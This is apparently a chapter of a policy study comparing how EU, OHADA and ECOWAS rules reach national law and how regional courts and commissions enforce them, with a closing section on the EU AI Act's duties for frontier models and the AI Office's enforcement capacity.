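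So the billions of euros in fines since 2018 are not good evidence that a regulation works better than a directive. The rise in Irish enforcement is just as hard to explain, because the Irish authority gained staff, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend, at the same time as it came under pressure from the Board, which is closer to what Downs and colleagues had in mind. The €1.2 billion fine on Meta is the clearest evidence that pressure mattered, because the Irish authority had investigated and still proposed no fine.

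As its supporters promised, direct applicability made the GDPR law in every member state on the same day, whereas some states have still not transposed the NIS2 directive two years after its deadline. But direct applicability did not make national authorities equally active, or even lead them to interpret the text the same way.

The one-stop-shop probably affected enforcement more than the switch from directive to regulation. It gave each large company one lead authority, so people in every member state came to depend on that authority's budget and willingness to act. In Hirshleifer's terms, this moved data protection towards a weakest-link problem, since a company can choose where to settle. The Board's power to overrule a lead authority partly offsets this. The EU could have combined a one-stop-shop with a directive, as NIS2 does for cloud providers, or a regulation with 27 independent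 enforcers.

The Digital Services Act comes closer to showing how much the choice of enforcer matters, because it is also a regulation and covers many of the same companies. Its record suggests that a central supervisor can bring cases against companies wherever they are headquartered, though three fines are a small sample. The EU chose a similar arrangement for general-purpose AI models, which the AI Office supervises.

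The French cookie fines help illustrate a drawback of central supervision. The Commission is a political body that also negotiates trade agreements, and it may hesitate to fine a company whose government threatens to retaliate. If it does, no national authority can enforce the platforms' risk duties in its place.

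## Why do ECOWAS rules reach national law so unevenly?

In 2006 ECOWAS also largely replaced treaties that each member had to ratify with supplementary acts, regulations and directives, which bind member states without ratification. It hoped common rules would take effect faster. But many of these instruments change nothing for companies or citizens until a government passes a law, opens an office or gives up revenue, and governments have done so at very different speeds.

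### The reform of 2006

Under the old system, decisions by the heads of state applied at once, while those of the Council of Ministers bound only the bloc's own institutions, according to ECOWAS's *New Regime for Community Acts*. Most lasting obligations went into protocols and conventions, which needed approval from national parliaments. The dates in ECOWAS's *Annexes 2015 Annual Report* (2022) show how long approval could take.

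| Text | Signed | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free movement of persons | May 1979 | April 1980 | 10 months |
| Right of residence | July 1986 | May 1989 | 2 years 10 months |
| Right of establishment | May 1990 | May 1992 | 2 years |
| Community Court of Justice | July 1991 | November 1996 | 5 years 4 months |
| Extradition | August 1994 | December 2005 | 11 years 4 months |
| Value added tax | July 1996 | Not by November 2015 | More than 19 years |
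| Democracy and good governance | December 2001 | February 2008 | 6 years 2 months |

By November 2015 the member states had signed 54 of these texts. Four were not in force, and eleven had taken effect only provisionally. The eleven included the 2006 reform, which after nine years had still not received the nine ratifications it needed, although the signatories were already applying it.

The treaty's new Article 9, introduced by ECOWAS (2006), makes supplementary acts binding on member states and "directly applicable" there, much like an OHADA uniform act. This goes further than the bloc's own summaries of the article. The heads of state can adopt these acts by a two-thirds majority, so one reluctant government can't necessarily block a text as it can in OHADA. Under the new Article 12, the ECOWAS Commission, the bloc's executive, only has to publish a text for it to enter into force on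 the date it specifies.

Many supplementary acts still await national action, partly because of how the heads of state write them. A sentence that begins "each Member State shall establish" can apply directly without imposing any duty on companies. National constitutions can also be an obstacle. In most French-speaking members, a ratified treaty overrides ordinary law without a separate statute, but Nigeria's constitution requires parliament to enact a treaty before the courts can enforce it. According to *Nigeria's data protection legal and institutional model* (Babalola, 2022), this rule kept ECOWAS's 2010 data protection act out of Nigerian courts in March 2021, although the country's acting president had signed it.

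### One act, fifteen governments

Almost everything in the 2010 act depends on a national authority. Under Article 5, organizations must declare most uses of personal data to that authority. They also need its permission to process genetic or biometric data. Its sworn officials carry out inspections, and it can withdraw permissions and impose fines. Article 35 forbids decisions with legal effect that rest only on automated profiling, a rule that would now cover many AI systems. In a country without an authority, nobody receives the declarations or checks the profiling.

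The act sets no deadline for any of this and doesn't require governments to notify the ECOWAS Commission of their laws. The authorities send their activity reports to national leaders. An EU directive sets a deadline and requires governments to notify the European Commission of their laws.

Four states had data protection laws before the act existed. The table shows when each of the fifteen member states at the time first had general rules.

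| State | First general rules | Years after the act |
|---|---|---|
| Cabo Verde | 2001 | Earlier |
| Burkina Faso | 2004 | Earlier |
| Senegal | 2008 | Earlier |
| Benin | 2009 | Earlier |
| Ghana | 2012 | 2 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 2013 | 3 |
| Mali | 2013 | 3 |
| Guinea | 2016 | 6 |
| Niger | 2017 | 7 |
| Nigeria | 2019 | 9 |
| Togo | 2019 | 9 |
| The Gambia | 2025 | 15 |
| Guinea-Bissau | None known | |
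| Liberia | None, bill in parliament | |
| Sierra Leone | None, policy approved | |

Most of the dates up to 2019 come from Babalola, who is inconsistent about two countries. Niger's rules are dated 2010 in one list and 2017 in another. Guinea is listed among the African countries with rules, but not among the ECOWAS members that legislated after the act.

The Gambia's data protection bill had stalled for several years (Oloyede and Adaramola, 2025, *Review of Gambia's Personal Data Protection and Privacy Act, 2025*). The president signed it on 7 November 2025, and it made the existing Information Commission the supervisor instead of creating a new body (ungovr, *Gambia*). Sierra Leone plans something similar: in April 2026 its cabinet approved a policy that would put data protection and access to information under one authority (Bangura, 2026, *Cabinet Approves first ever Data Protection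 Policy*). Liberia's president had sent a bill to the House of Representatives by mid-2025, and ungovr's *Liberia* describes parliament as still considering it in early 2026. Liberia has no data protection authority, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Liberia*.

Twelve of the fifteen countries that were ECOWAS members in 2010 now have rules, including nine of today's twelve members. Of the eleven that had none in 2010, six either took at least nine years to adopt them or still have none.

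These figures probably overstate the act's influence. Nobody knows how many of the eight later laws would have passed without it. The African Union adopted its own data protection convention in 2014, and Nigeria's 2019 rules largely copy the EU's GDPR. A national law may also fall short of the act's requirements. The act requires independent authorities whose members have immunity and a duty of secrecy, but Babalola points out that Ghana's president appoints and dismisses the members of its authority, who have no immunity and swear no oath of secrecy.

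### Nigeria's nine years

A shortage of expertise can't explain Nigeria's delay, because the country has the region's largest population and plenty of lawyers who could draft a statute. A 2010 bill went no further than its first reading in parliament, and a 2011 bill never reached the president. The House of Representatives passed one in 2015 that failed in the Senate, and two more failed in 2016 and 2017. Parliament finally passed a bill in 2019, but the president refused to sign it.

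In January of that year, Nigeria's information technology agency issued a data protection regulation under its own powers. Babalola calls this a face-saving move and lists doubts about whether the agency had the authority to regulate the subject. Still, the country now had general rules, an agency that could enforce them and penalties for breaking them.

In July 2021 Babalola, who is also a practising lawyer, asked the ECOWAS Court to order Nigeria to pass a comprehensive law. The government replied with a list of twelve existing legal texts, from the constitution to a consumer code for telephone companies. On 13 March 2023 the court sided with the government. In the judgment, quoted in Babalola's *The Sweet and Sour Parts of the ECOWAS Court's Decision*, the judges accepted that parliament had not enacted the supplementary act and said that one comprehensive law would be more practical.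 But they held that a state may use several texts, including ones that parliament did not pass. They looked at whom the rules protect, how the authorities carry them out and what remedies people have, and found that Nigeria's rules met the act's aim "unless the contrary is proven".

The court thus read the supplementary act much as EU judges read a directive: it binds states to a result but lets them choose the form. This makes it easier for governments with slow parliaments to comply, but it also leaves a claimant to prove that rules which look adequate on paper fail in practice. Because the case began after the 2019 regulation, the court did not have to decide whether nine years without general rules had been a breach.

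Nigeria's new president signed a data protection act in June 2023, three months after the ruling, although Babalola had feared that the ruling would make the country complacent. The case may have had little to do with the act, because a bill had been in parliament since October 2022.

### The revised act of July 2026

ECOWAS opened a consultation on a new version of the Supplementary Act in October 2024. ECOWAS's *Member States Experts Validate the Revised Supplementary Act* (2024) reports that officials from telecommunications ministries and data protection authorities approved a draft in Accra that November, with support from the EU and the German government. The ECOWAS Parliament gave a favourable opinion on 15 May 2026 (allAfrica, *Ecowas Parliament Endorses Eliminating Roaming Charges*, 2026). The heads of state adopted the act on 19 July, twenty months after the officials approved the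 draft (ECOWAS, *Final Communique*, 2026).

The 2010 act followed the EU's 1995 directive, and the revised act moves closer to the GDPR. *ECOWAS Strengthens Its Data Protection Framework* (Lukanda, 2026) reports that the revised act strengthens the independence of national authorities and encourages them to cooperate, which Lukanda expects to lead to more coordinated investigations. Companies can expect to be required to keep records of how they use data and to report breaches, and some will have to appoint data protection officers. Standard contract clauses should make data transfers within the region easier, while transfers out of Africa will need stricter safeguards. Lukanda works for a law firm that advises businesses on data protection, and so has some reason to emphasize their obligations.

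All this gives the authorities more work, because they have to read the breach reports and check the records. APAnews' *Africa adopts five year roadmap for digital sovereignty* describes an African declaration that found existing regulators short of money, independence and technical skill. If AI developers had to report incidents, similar regulators would handle the reports.

Lukanda expects national implementation to follow, so the revised act, like the old one, has to be written into each state's law. The states that already have laws will probably need to amend them, including the Gambia, whose law was eight months old when the heads of state met. Sierra Leone and Liberia are better placed because they haven't passed their laws yet and can include the new standard.

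The EU switched to a regulation for personal data, but ECOWAS kept the supplementary act, even though ECOWAS chose a regulation for mobile roaming in the same package of digital rules.

### Air taxes and open borders

The heads of state also decided that members should remove their taxes on air transport and reduce passenger charges for airport services and security, to make expensive flights within West Africa cheaper. By July 2026 only Côte d'Ivoire had removed the taxes. The communique applauds it for that but doesn't mention whether it had also cut the charges.

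The other eleven states have been told to consult across ministries, revise their tax laws and win the support of airport service providers. A ministry of finance can do all of this in a few months if it wants to. The decision is hard to obey because governments lose revenue and airports lose income, while much of the benefit goes to passengers from other countries. Downs and colleagues would predict this pattern. Nigeria and Ghana have much larger administrations than Togo or the Gambia, and they had not complied either. ECOWAS has set up a committee to press governments and wants development banks to help fund airport improvements in states that take steps to comply.

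Free movement of persons began better. The 1979 protocol provided first for visa-free entry to another member state for up to ninety days, then for the right to live and work there, and finally for the right to set up a business. The first phase was in force within a year, and the heads of state still count free movement among the bloc's greatest achievements. The protocols on residence and establishment followed in 1986 and 1990, and each took two to three years to enter into force.

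Governments have also applied the rights of residence and establishment less evenly than visa-free entry. A government can honour visa-free entry mostly by letting travellers through, though border guards may still ask for bribes. A right of residence needs offices that issue permits, and a right of establishment means opening trades to foreign competition. Ghana's investment act of 2013, for example, reserved petty trading in markets for Ghanaians, which led to repeated disputes with Nigerian shopkeepers. Chayes and Chayes drew the same contrast between nuclear test bans, which require states to refrain from testing, and sulphur dioxide treaties, which require them to act to cut emissions.

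### What holds the texts back

Money is one cause. ECOWAS depends on a 0.5 percent levy on goods imported from outside the region, which member governments collect at customs and are supposed to pass on. The 2006 reform reserved the bloc's rotating chair for states that effectively apply the levy rules. In the same month, a Nigerian minister told the Council of Ministers that progress on the levy would show how committed the members were (ECOWAS, 2006). Twenty years later the heads of state again expressed concern about arrears and told the ECOWAS Commission to get them paid before the end of 2026. Arrears leave the Commission with less to spend on drafting help and on checking what governments have done, though parliaments can still pass data protection laws. Arrears may also explain why the EU and Germany supported the revision of the data protection act.

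Legal tradition matters as well, though its effect is hard to separate from other factors. All eight French-speaking countries that belonged to ECOWAS in 2010 now have data protection rules, compared with three of the five English-speaking countries and one of the two Portuguese-speaking ones. Familiarity may explain the difference. France has had a data protection authority since 1978, and officials who trained in French law knew what one looked like, which would fit the transplant effect. Constitutional rules on treaties can't be the reason, because the act needed a national law everywhere. The three countries without rules, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Sierra Leone, are among the region's poorest, but so are Mali and Niger, which have laws.

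ECOWAS also keeps poor track of what its members do. Its 2015 annual report ranked all fifteen by how many protocols and conventions they had ratified, but the ranking is a bad guide to national law. Cabo Verde came last, although it had the region's first data protection law, while Sierra Leone tied for fifth and still has none. The ranking also leaves out supplementary acts, which members don't ratify because the reform removed that slow step. ECOWAS doesn't seem to publish anything like the EU's Single Market Scoreboard, which shows which governments are late in putting EU rules into national law.

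Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, which had ranked first, joint second and joint fifth for ratification, left ECOWAS in January 2025. Free movement now depends on what the three governments agree to, and the ECOWAS heads of state hope that talks will protect it. The three countries' data protection laws did not depend on membership, because each is a national statute that stays in force until it is repealed. A directly applicable text normally stops applying when a state leaves, unless the state decides to keep it, as Britain did with the GDPR. This is an argument for national legislation in a bloc that might lose members, and supporters of uniform law rarely have to answer it.

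### Six states that belong to both blocs

Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Senegal and Togo are members of both OHADA and ECOWAS. If an OHADA text takes effect in one of these countries and an ECOWAS text doesn't, the country's wealth can't be the whole explanation. The table compares one uniform act with two duties that need a national law.

| State | OHADA's revised insolvency act in force | National penalties for OHADA offences | General data protection law | Rank in ratifying ECOWAS texts, 2015 |
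|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benin | December 2015 | 2011 | 2009 | 11 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | December 2015 | Probably 2017 | 2013 | 12 |
| Guinea | December 2015 | By May 2017 | 2016 | 10 |
| Guinea-Bissau | December 2015 | None by the end of 2017 | None known | 14 |
| Senegal | December 2015 | 1998 | 2008 | Joint 5 |
| Togo | December 2015 | 2015 | 2019 | Joint 2 |

The uniform act came into force on the same day in all six countries, including Guinea-Bissau, which has neither the penalties nor the data protection law, and Senegal, which had both before any of the others.

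The penalties column matters most because it compares rules within the same bloc that differ only in whether governments must act. When OHADA's members had to act, they were no quicker than ECOWAS's. Côte d'Ivoire had a data protection law three years after the ECOWAS act but took about two decades to set penalties for OHADA offences. So OHADA doesn't seem to have more influence over governments in general than ECOWAS does. Its advantage is that most of a uniform act requires no action from them.

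This separates the effect of the legal instrument from that of state capacity fairly well when the question is whether a text becomes law, but much less well when the question is whether anyone applies it. The insolvency act's simplified procedure for small firms, for example, was in force everywhere but hardly used. If OHADA adopted the 2010 data protection act word for word as a uniform act, companies in Guinea-Bissau would be required to declare their databases starting ninety days after publication, but there would be no office to receive the declarations.

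The two columns also differ in subject matter. Banks use OHADA's collateral rules because they make money from them. Data protection imposes costs on companies, while its benefits go to people who may not know that anyone has misused their data. Some of the uniform act's apparent strength therefore comes from its subject, business law, rather than its legal form.

The two blocs also differ in the support they get from lawyers. OHADA's national commissions include business lawyers who know the French law that its acts draw on. The experts who approved the draft of the revised ECOWAS act came from telecommunications ministries and existing data protection authorities, so a country without such an authority sent only ministry experts. Donors funded both blocs' work, but the amounts aren't known well enough to compare.

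Five of the six states also share a legal tradition and French as an official language, so we can learn little from the comparison about Ghana or Nigeria. Nigeria's constitution might delay a uniform act just as it delayed the data protection act, and then the uniform act would be directly applicable according to the regional text but not in practice.

The ECOWAS digital package of July 2026 makes a cleaner comparison possible. It includes a roaming regulation and a revised data protection act, and the same ministries in the same twelve countries will handle both. The regulation should become law in all twelve without national statutes. If telephone companies in Guinea-Bissau and Liberia still charge roaming fees in 2028 while those in Senegal have stopped, the cause will be the regulators and the companies, not the form of the text.

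## Can regional courts and commissions make member states comply?

Governments were slow to set penalties for OHADA offences, to transpose NIS2 and to create the data protection authorities that ECOWAS wanted. A bloc therefore needs some way to press a government that does not act. In the EU, the European Commission sues governments, while in ECOWAS individuals can sue them. OHADA's court mostly settles disputes between private parties, and hardly anyone takes a government there for neglecting its duties.

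| | EU | OHADA | ECOWAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can bring a case? | The Commission or another member state, against a government | Mostly companies and individuals, against each other | Individuals, against a government that violates their human rights; also member states and the ECOWAS Commission |
| What can the court order? | A finding of breach, then fines | A final judgment between the parties | Compensation, the release of a prisoner, an investigation |
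| What if the loser ignores it? | The Commission can ask for fines, including daily ones | National bailiffs enforce the judgment | Heads of state may impose sanctions, but have not done so over a judgment |

### How the EU takes a government to court

The European Commission often starts with an informal dialogue. It reports that it opened 255 of these between January and November 2025, and that 75 percent of the dialogues it closed did not lead to a formal case.

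If talks fail, the Commission can open infringement proceedings under Article 258 of the EU treaty. It first sends the government a letter of formal notice, which typically gives it two months to reply. In September 2026, the Commission sent these letters to 18 countries over electricity rules on choosing a supplier and sharing energy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion that explains the breach and sets a final deadline. After that, it can take the state to the Court of Justice.

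The Court's first judgment normally only declares that the state has broken EU law. If the state still doesn't comply, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for a fine under Article 260. But if a state has not notified the national rules a directive requires, the Court can fine it in the first judgment. The Court of Justice of the EU did this in August 2025 in *Commission v Ireland* (2025), which concerned a directive on work-life balance. The Commission had accepted during the case that Ireland had by then fully transposed the directive, but Ireland still had to pay €1.54 million, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland fined €1.54 million for directive delay* (2025). A government therefore can't escape a fine by acting just before the ruling.

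Spain still hadn't fully transposed the same directive when the Court of Justice of the EU examined its case, and the Court ordered it to pay €6.8 million, plus €19,700 for every further day of delay. In January 2026, the Court ordered Bulgaria to pay €1.5 million, plus €9,000 a day if the failure continued, over a renewable energy directive due in June 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Bulgaria ordered to pay €1.5 million* (2026).

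These are small sums for a government. Ireland's fine is about 30 cents per resident, and its data protection authority fined TikTok more than 300 times as much in the same year. Daily penalties may add more pressure because they keep growing, though Bulgaria's would reach only about €3.3 million in a year. Convictions are also rare because the Commission prefers to find a solution with the government, as The Brussels Times' *Belgium fined over €4 million for late transposition of EU directives* reports.

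Proceedings for late transposition lasted 15.2 months on average in 2025, down from 18 the year before. On 1 December 2025, the Commission had 664 other single market cases open, mostly about directives that states had transposed or applied incorrectly. According to the European Commission, these lasted 44.5 months on average, and states that lost in Court took a further 64 months on average to comply. The target for compliance is 18 months, and only Malta, Poland and Slovakia meet it. At these average speeds, a state that contested a case and lost could delay compliance for about nine years, not counting the time the judges took.

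Early fines may explain part of this difference, but late transposition is also easier to prove and to fix. A government can pass a missing law in a few months, whereas many of the slower cases concern polluted air or water, which takes years to clean up.

The Commission can also pursue a state that has the right law but doesn't enforce it. In 1999, the Court ruled that Ireland had incorrectly transposed a directive on environmental impact assessments. Ireland changed its law but did not enforce the changes, and significant peat cutting went on without planning permission or assessments. The Commission sent a letter in July 2019 and a reasoned opinion a year later. The European Commission (2026) reports that Ireland has since taken significant action to halt cutting by its state-owned peat company, so the pressure seems to have worked, but only two decades after the judgment.

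Regulations need this kind of policing too. Of the 170 new cases in the year to December 2025, 47 were about states that had wrongly applied regulations, decisions or the EU treaties. But direct applicability does remove cases about late implementation. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are outside the EU but follow single market rules, supervised by the EFTA Surveillance Authority. EU regulations apply directly in Liechtenstein, while Iceland and Norway must first put them into national law. In December 2025, the authority had 86 open cases against Iceland for late implementation of regulations and 11 against Norway. It had none against Liechtenstein, which has by far the smallest population of the three.

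### OHADA's court and the judges below it

The Common Court of Justice and Arbitration in Abidjan hears final appeals under the uniform acts and can decide them itself. Dickerson reports that by June 2012, about fifteen years after it was set up, the court had received 1,172 cases and decided 563. Half came from Côte d'Ivoire, where the court sits. Cameroon sent 159 and Senegal 84, and the other fourteen states together sent fewer than 350. Distance and cost probably explain much of the difference, although appellants no longer need a legal address in Côte d'Ivoire.

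The court works entirely in writing. Lawyers in Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire told the evaluators for IFC and OHADA that a decision could take two years. The court decided 156 cases in 2014, 199 in 2015 and 205 in 2016. It was receiving 230 to 250 new cases a year, so its backlog must have grown. In the first five months of 2017, it decided 147 cases, fast enough to start reducing the backlog. The court says the average wait fell to about six months that year.

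The new court in Abidjan took over business cases from the national supreme courts, but in the early years some of them kept hearing these cases in violation of the treaty. Dickerson reports that this is now less common and that the supreme courts forward the cases to Abidjan, although some litigants still appeal to the national supreme courts.

Lower-court judges can follow the Common Court only if they know what it has decided. In 2003, it advised that the judge who handles urgent matters may evict tenants for unpaid rent. Lower courts in several states followed this opinion, but within two years two trial courts in Cameroon had ruled the other way. Dickerson thinks they probably had not seen the opinion. When asked in 2013 about the court's decisions, a magistrate in English-speaking Cameroon pointed to the presiding judge's bookshelves and called them "empty cupboards". The court's judgments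 are also only in French.

The IFC evaluation drew a lesson from such problems, which it calls "legal security versus judicial security". Legal security means clear, modern rules, and judicial security means that courts apply them predictably. OHADA had achieved legal security in the areas studied, but judicial security lagged behind. For example, when a bank uses the collateral act to take over a mortgaged property, the borrower can still sue, so the takeover clause works only if the judge refuses to take the case. Some judges in Côte d'Ivoire have refused such cases, but lawyers there said that judges across the region still needed training in the new rules.

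A judgment can also be hard to enforce in another member state. *Legal Integration and Circulation of Courts Decisions in the OHADA Area* (Gbaguidi, 2018) explains that a judgment from one OHADA state remains a foreign judgment in the others, even when it applies a uniform act. The winning party generally needs an enforcement order, called an exequatur, from a local court. Cameroon sets four conditions for this order, while Senegal in effect sets six. An Ivorian court once refused to enforce a Malian judgment because of a formality that was not among the conditions. A debtor can exploit these differences by moving to a state where enforcement is harder.

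Gbaguidi nevertheless defends the check for now, because courts in the region are not all independent or honest enough for their neighbours to trust them automatically. A ruling from the Common Court needs no exequatur. A national official only confirms that the document is genuine, though this can take a few weeks. National bailiffs then enforce the ruling, and the loser may try to hide assets. The court does not collect data on whether losers comply, but it told Dickerson that it had received no appeals complaining that a ruling had not been enforced.

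### Who polices OHADA's governments?

OHADA's court can correct a judge who misapplies a uniform act, but it rarely deals with governments that fail to set criminal penalties or computerize their company registers. Dickerson notes that member states are involved in its cases only when they request an advisory opinion or act commercially, typically through a state-owned company. The treaty lets one state bring a dispute with another before the court, but governments that have neglected their own duties have little reason to sue others for the same failure. OHADA's secretariat cannot sue them on the organization's behalf, as the European Commission can for the EU.

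The secretariat also doesn't systematically track what governments do. The Council of Ministers decided in December 2011 to follow up on each state's implementation, yet the IFC evaluators found no scorecard showing which states were behind. According to the evaluation, OHADA first tried to assess its work with data in June 2017, more than twenty years after its founding, by asking states for business registration figures.

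The court may also be cautious when a government's interests are at stake. It has given broad immunity to companies that are at least majority-owned by a state, even when they do ordinary business. In 2005, for example, it granted Togo Télécom immunity in a dispute over about 119 million CFA francs (almost $250,000). Dickerson suggests the court may have feared that a state would not enforce a judgment against its own company. A state-owned AI developer could benefit from the same caution.

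### Judgments that ECOWAS governments ignore

The first person to bring a case to the ECOWAS Court was Olajide Afolabi, a Nigerian trader who could not complete a purchase of goods in Benin because Nigeria had closed the border. The court called the complaint serious but dismissed it because individuals had no right to sue. The member states changed the rules in 2005. Anyone can now bring a case over a human rights violation in a member state without going through the national courts first (Mutangi, 2021). The Nigerian data protection case reached the court after this reform.

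The ECOWAS Court can't execute its own judgments. Under Article 24 of its protocol, its chief registrar sends a writ to the state concerned, which is supposed to carry it out under its own rules of civil procedure, according to THISDAY's *ECOWAS Court Turns to Media as Enforcement Gap Threatens Impact* (2026). That state is often the one that lost the case.

Estimates of compliance vary, but all are low. Mutangi examined 75 human rights decisions and found that states had fully or partly implemented fewer than half. Justice Dupe Atoki, a judge of the ECOWAS Court, put its enforcement rate at 34 percent (TheNigeriaLawyer). The court's president put it at 22 percent in 2025 (Olayemi, *ECOWAS Court seeks regional cooperation to enforce judgments*) and at about 30 percent when opening the 2025/2026 legal year (APAnews, *ECOWAS Court urges member states to enforce courts judgments*). These figures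 may count partial compliance differently, so they don't show a trend. Mutangi found no data on what had happened to most of the court's decisions.

Wealth doesn't explain the difference in compliance between Nigeria and Niger. Nigeria, where the court sits, had implemented only 10 of 66 judgments in 25 years, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Implemented Only 10 of 66 Cases Passed in 25 Years*. Niger, one of the region's poorest countries, had a compliance record close to 100 percent in Mutangi's study, especially when the court ordered it to pay money. It paid 435 million CFA francs (about €660,000) to the family of President Ibrahim Maïnassara, whom armed men had killed in 1999, and 10 million to Hadijatou Mani Koraou, who had been held in servitude. Mutangi attributes Niger's compliance to the government's wish to appear democratic after a coup.

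States are generally more willing to pay than to change their behaviour. The Gambia paid compensation in the case of Ebrima Manneh but never released him from detention. It also paid damages over the murder of Deyda Hydara but had not carried out the investigation the court ordered. Payment takes one decision by a finance ministry, while an investigation may expose people in the government.

Each state must also name a national authority to receive the court's writs. Mutangi counted only six that had done so: Burkina Faso, Ghana, Guinea, Mali, Nigeria and Togo. Burkina Faso and Mali have since left the bloc. The number has probably risen, because authorities from eight countries attended a meeting in Cotonou in June 2026 (Dankwah, 2026, *ECOWAS Court seeks stronger compliance with judgments*). The court's president urged the remaining states there to name theirs. Naming an authority doesn't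 guarantee compliance, since Nigeria ignored most judgments despite having one, and Niger paid without one.

National judges can also block enforcement. Ghana's High Court refused to recognize an ECOWAS judgment in favour of Chude Mba, even though Ghana had named an authority.

Article 77 of the ECOWAS treaty lets the heads of state suspend a member's loans, projects or voting rights, and the bloc's sanctions act covers states that don't meet their obligations. But Mutangi found no evidence that the heads of state had ever used sanctions to enforce a judgment. Atoki pointed out that the court has no procedure for triggering them, and proposed that a committee of ministers supervise compliance, as in the European human rights system. Heads of state may also hesitate to punish a colleague for something their own governments do.

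So far, the court has relied on persuasion. In a 2020 case, it ordered Senegal to report within six months on what it had done to comply, its first such order. It has met officials in Guinea, Nigeria and Sierra Leone and trained journalists to report on unenforced judgments. In November 2026, its new president, Charlyne Brumskine, asked members of the ECOWAS Parliament to press their governments, according to Graphic Online's *Non-enforcement of judgments denies citizens justice twice* (2026).

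### Who would sue over an AI safety rule?

Businesses bring cases to OHADA's court because they have money at stake, and victims go to the ECOWAS Court because they want a remedy. Suppose a developer releases a frontier model without the required tests and the national authority does nothing. Until the model causes harm, nobody has lost money or been injured, and perhaps nobody outside the company knows it skipped the tests.

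A further legal obstacle is that people harmed by an EU member state's breach of EU law can win damages only if the rule was meant to give them rights. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026) applied this condition to two cases about decisions by national courts. A Romanian farmer lost agricultural aid after officials found that less of his land was eligible than he had claimed. He could not win damages, because the rules on measuring farmland protect the EU's finances. Workers dismissed by a Portuguese airline in 1993 may be able to win damages, because the directive they relied on protects workers when a business changes hands.

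A duty to test a model or to report incidents to an authority would probably be more like the farmland rules, because it protects the public in general. A bloc could change this by writing individual rights into the law, such as a right for people harmed in an incident to see the developer's report. That would help only people who already knew they had been harmed.

Claimants would come forward after a serious accident, when compensation might be the only remedy left. They would have to prove that the government's failure had contributed to the harm. The ECOWAS record suggests that a government might pay them and still not hire the inspectors who could prevent the next accident.

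The European Commission doesn't need a victim to bring a case against a member state, so its procedure suits safety duties better than private claims do. But someone must still notice the failure, and in AI the people best placed to notice are often the developer's own employees. The procedure is also so slow that many frontier models would be out of use before a case ended. The EU can avoid part of this delay because the Commission can fine the developers of such models directly, without first suing a government.

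## Who enforces frontier AI safety duties in the EU, and with what capacity?

The AI Act puts safety duties on frontier developers, and the Commission's AI Office enforces them. For most other uses of AI, the Act relies on authorities that each member state must appoint, and most states were late in doing so. The Act therefore makes it possible to compare central and national enforcement under one directly applicable text, although the two kinds of authority supervise different duties.

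### Which models the strictest duties cover

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in just under twelve days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities match those of models above it.

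The AI Act has one threshold and one body that applies it, so no state can narrow its coverage, whereas the first NIS directive let each state choose which companies it covered. But outsiders can't see how much computing power a training run used, so the AI Office depends on what providers tell it and on rough estimates. Developers also keep getting more capability from the same computing power, so the 2024 threshold could come to miss important models unless the Commission uses its authority to adjust it.

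### What each duty demands of a supervisor

Article 55 puts four duties on the providers of these models.

| Duty | What the provider must do | What the supervisor must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and document the tests | Judge whether the tests were hard enough, and run its own |
| Risk mitigation | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Try to get around the safeguards, and order better ones |
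| Incident reporting | Report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay | Read reports quickly, ask follow-up questions, and find out about incidents that nobody reported |
| Cybersecurity | Protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on | Examine the company's defences, often on another continent |

A lawyer can check in an afternoon that a provider's report has a chapter on cyberattacks, but judging whether its findings are reliable is much harder. Suppose the model failed to break into a simulated company network in the provider's tests. The model may be incapable of it, or the testers may have given it only two attempts and poor tools. To find out, the supervisor has to run the model with better tools and many more attempts, probably using a version without the safeguards that customers get. That requires access to the model, computing power and researchers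 who know the latest methods.

Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A provider that signs the code writes a framework for managing these risks. For each model, it must consider at least these four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, uses criteria set in advance to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if it isn't. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release.

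The Code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Signing is voluntary. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. A provider that does not sign still owes the four duties and has to show another way of meeting them.

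The Code carries less legal weight than a technical standard would. In EU product law, a company that follows a harmonised standard (one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) is presumed to comply. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act, published in the Official Journal on 24 July, confirms that codes of practice give no such presumption. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. So the Office can't decide whether a provider complies with the Act merely by checking whether it follows the Code. It has to form its own view of each model, which requires more expertise than checking compliance with a standard.

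### New powers and 36 evaluators

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate models, and order a provider to fix a problem. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A company with €20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to €600 million. The GDPR and the Digital Services Act allow higher maximum fines.

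A few days earlier, the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission later sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers, or about one per evaluator, according to an Agence Europe report that Soares links to. This ratio understates the Office's capacity, because only some of those providers have models with systemic risk and the Office has other staff for legal and policy work. But the Commission has several times as many people working on the Digital Services Act, and few of them need to test a frontier model.

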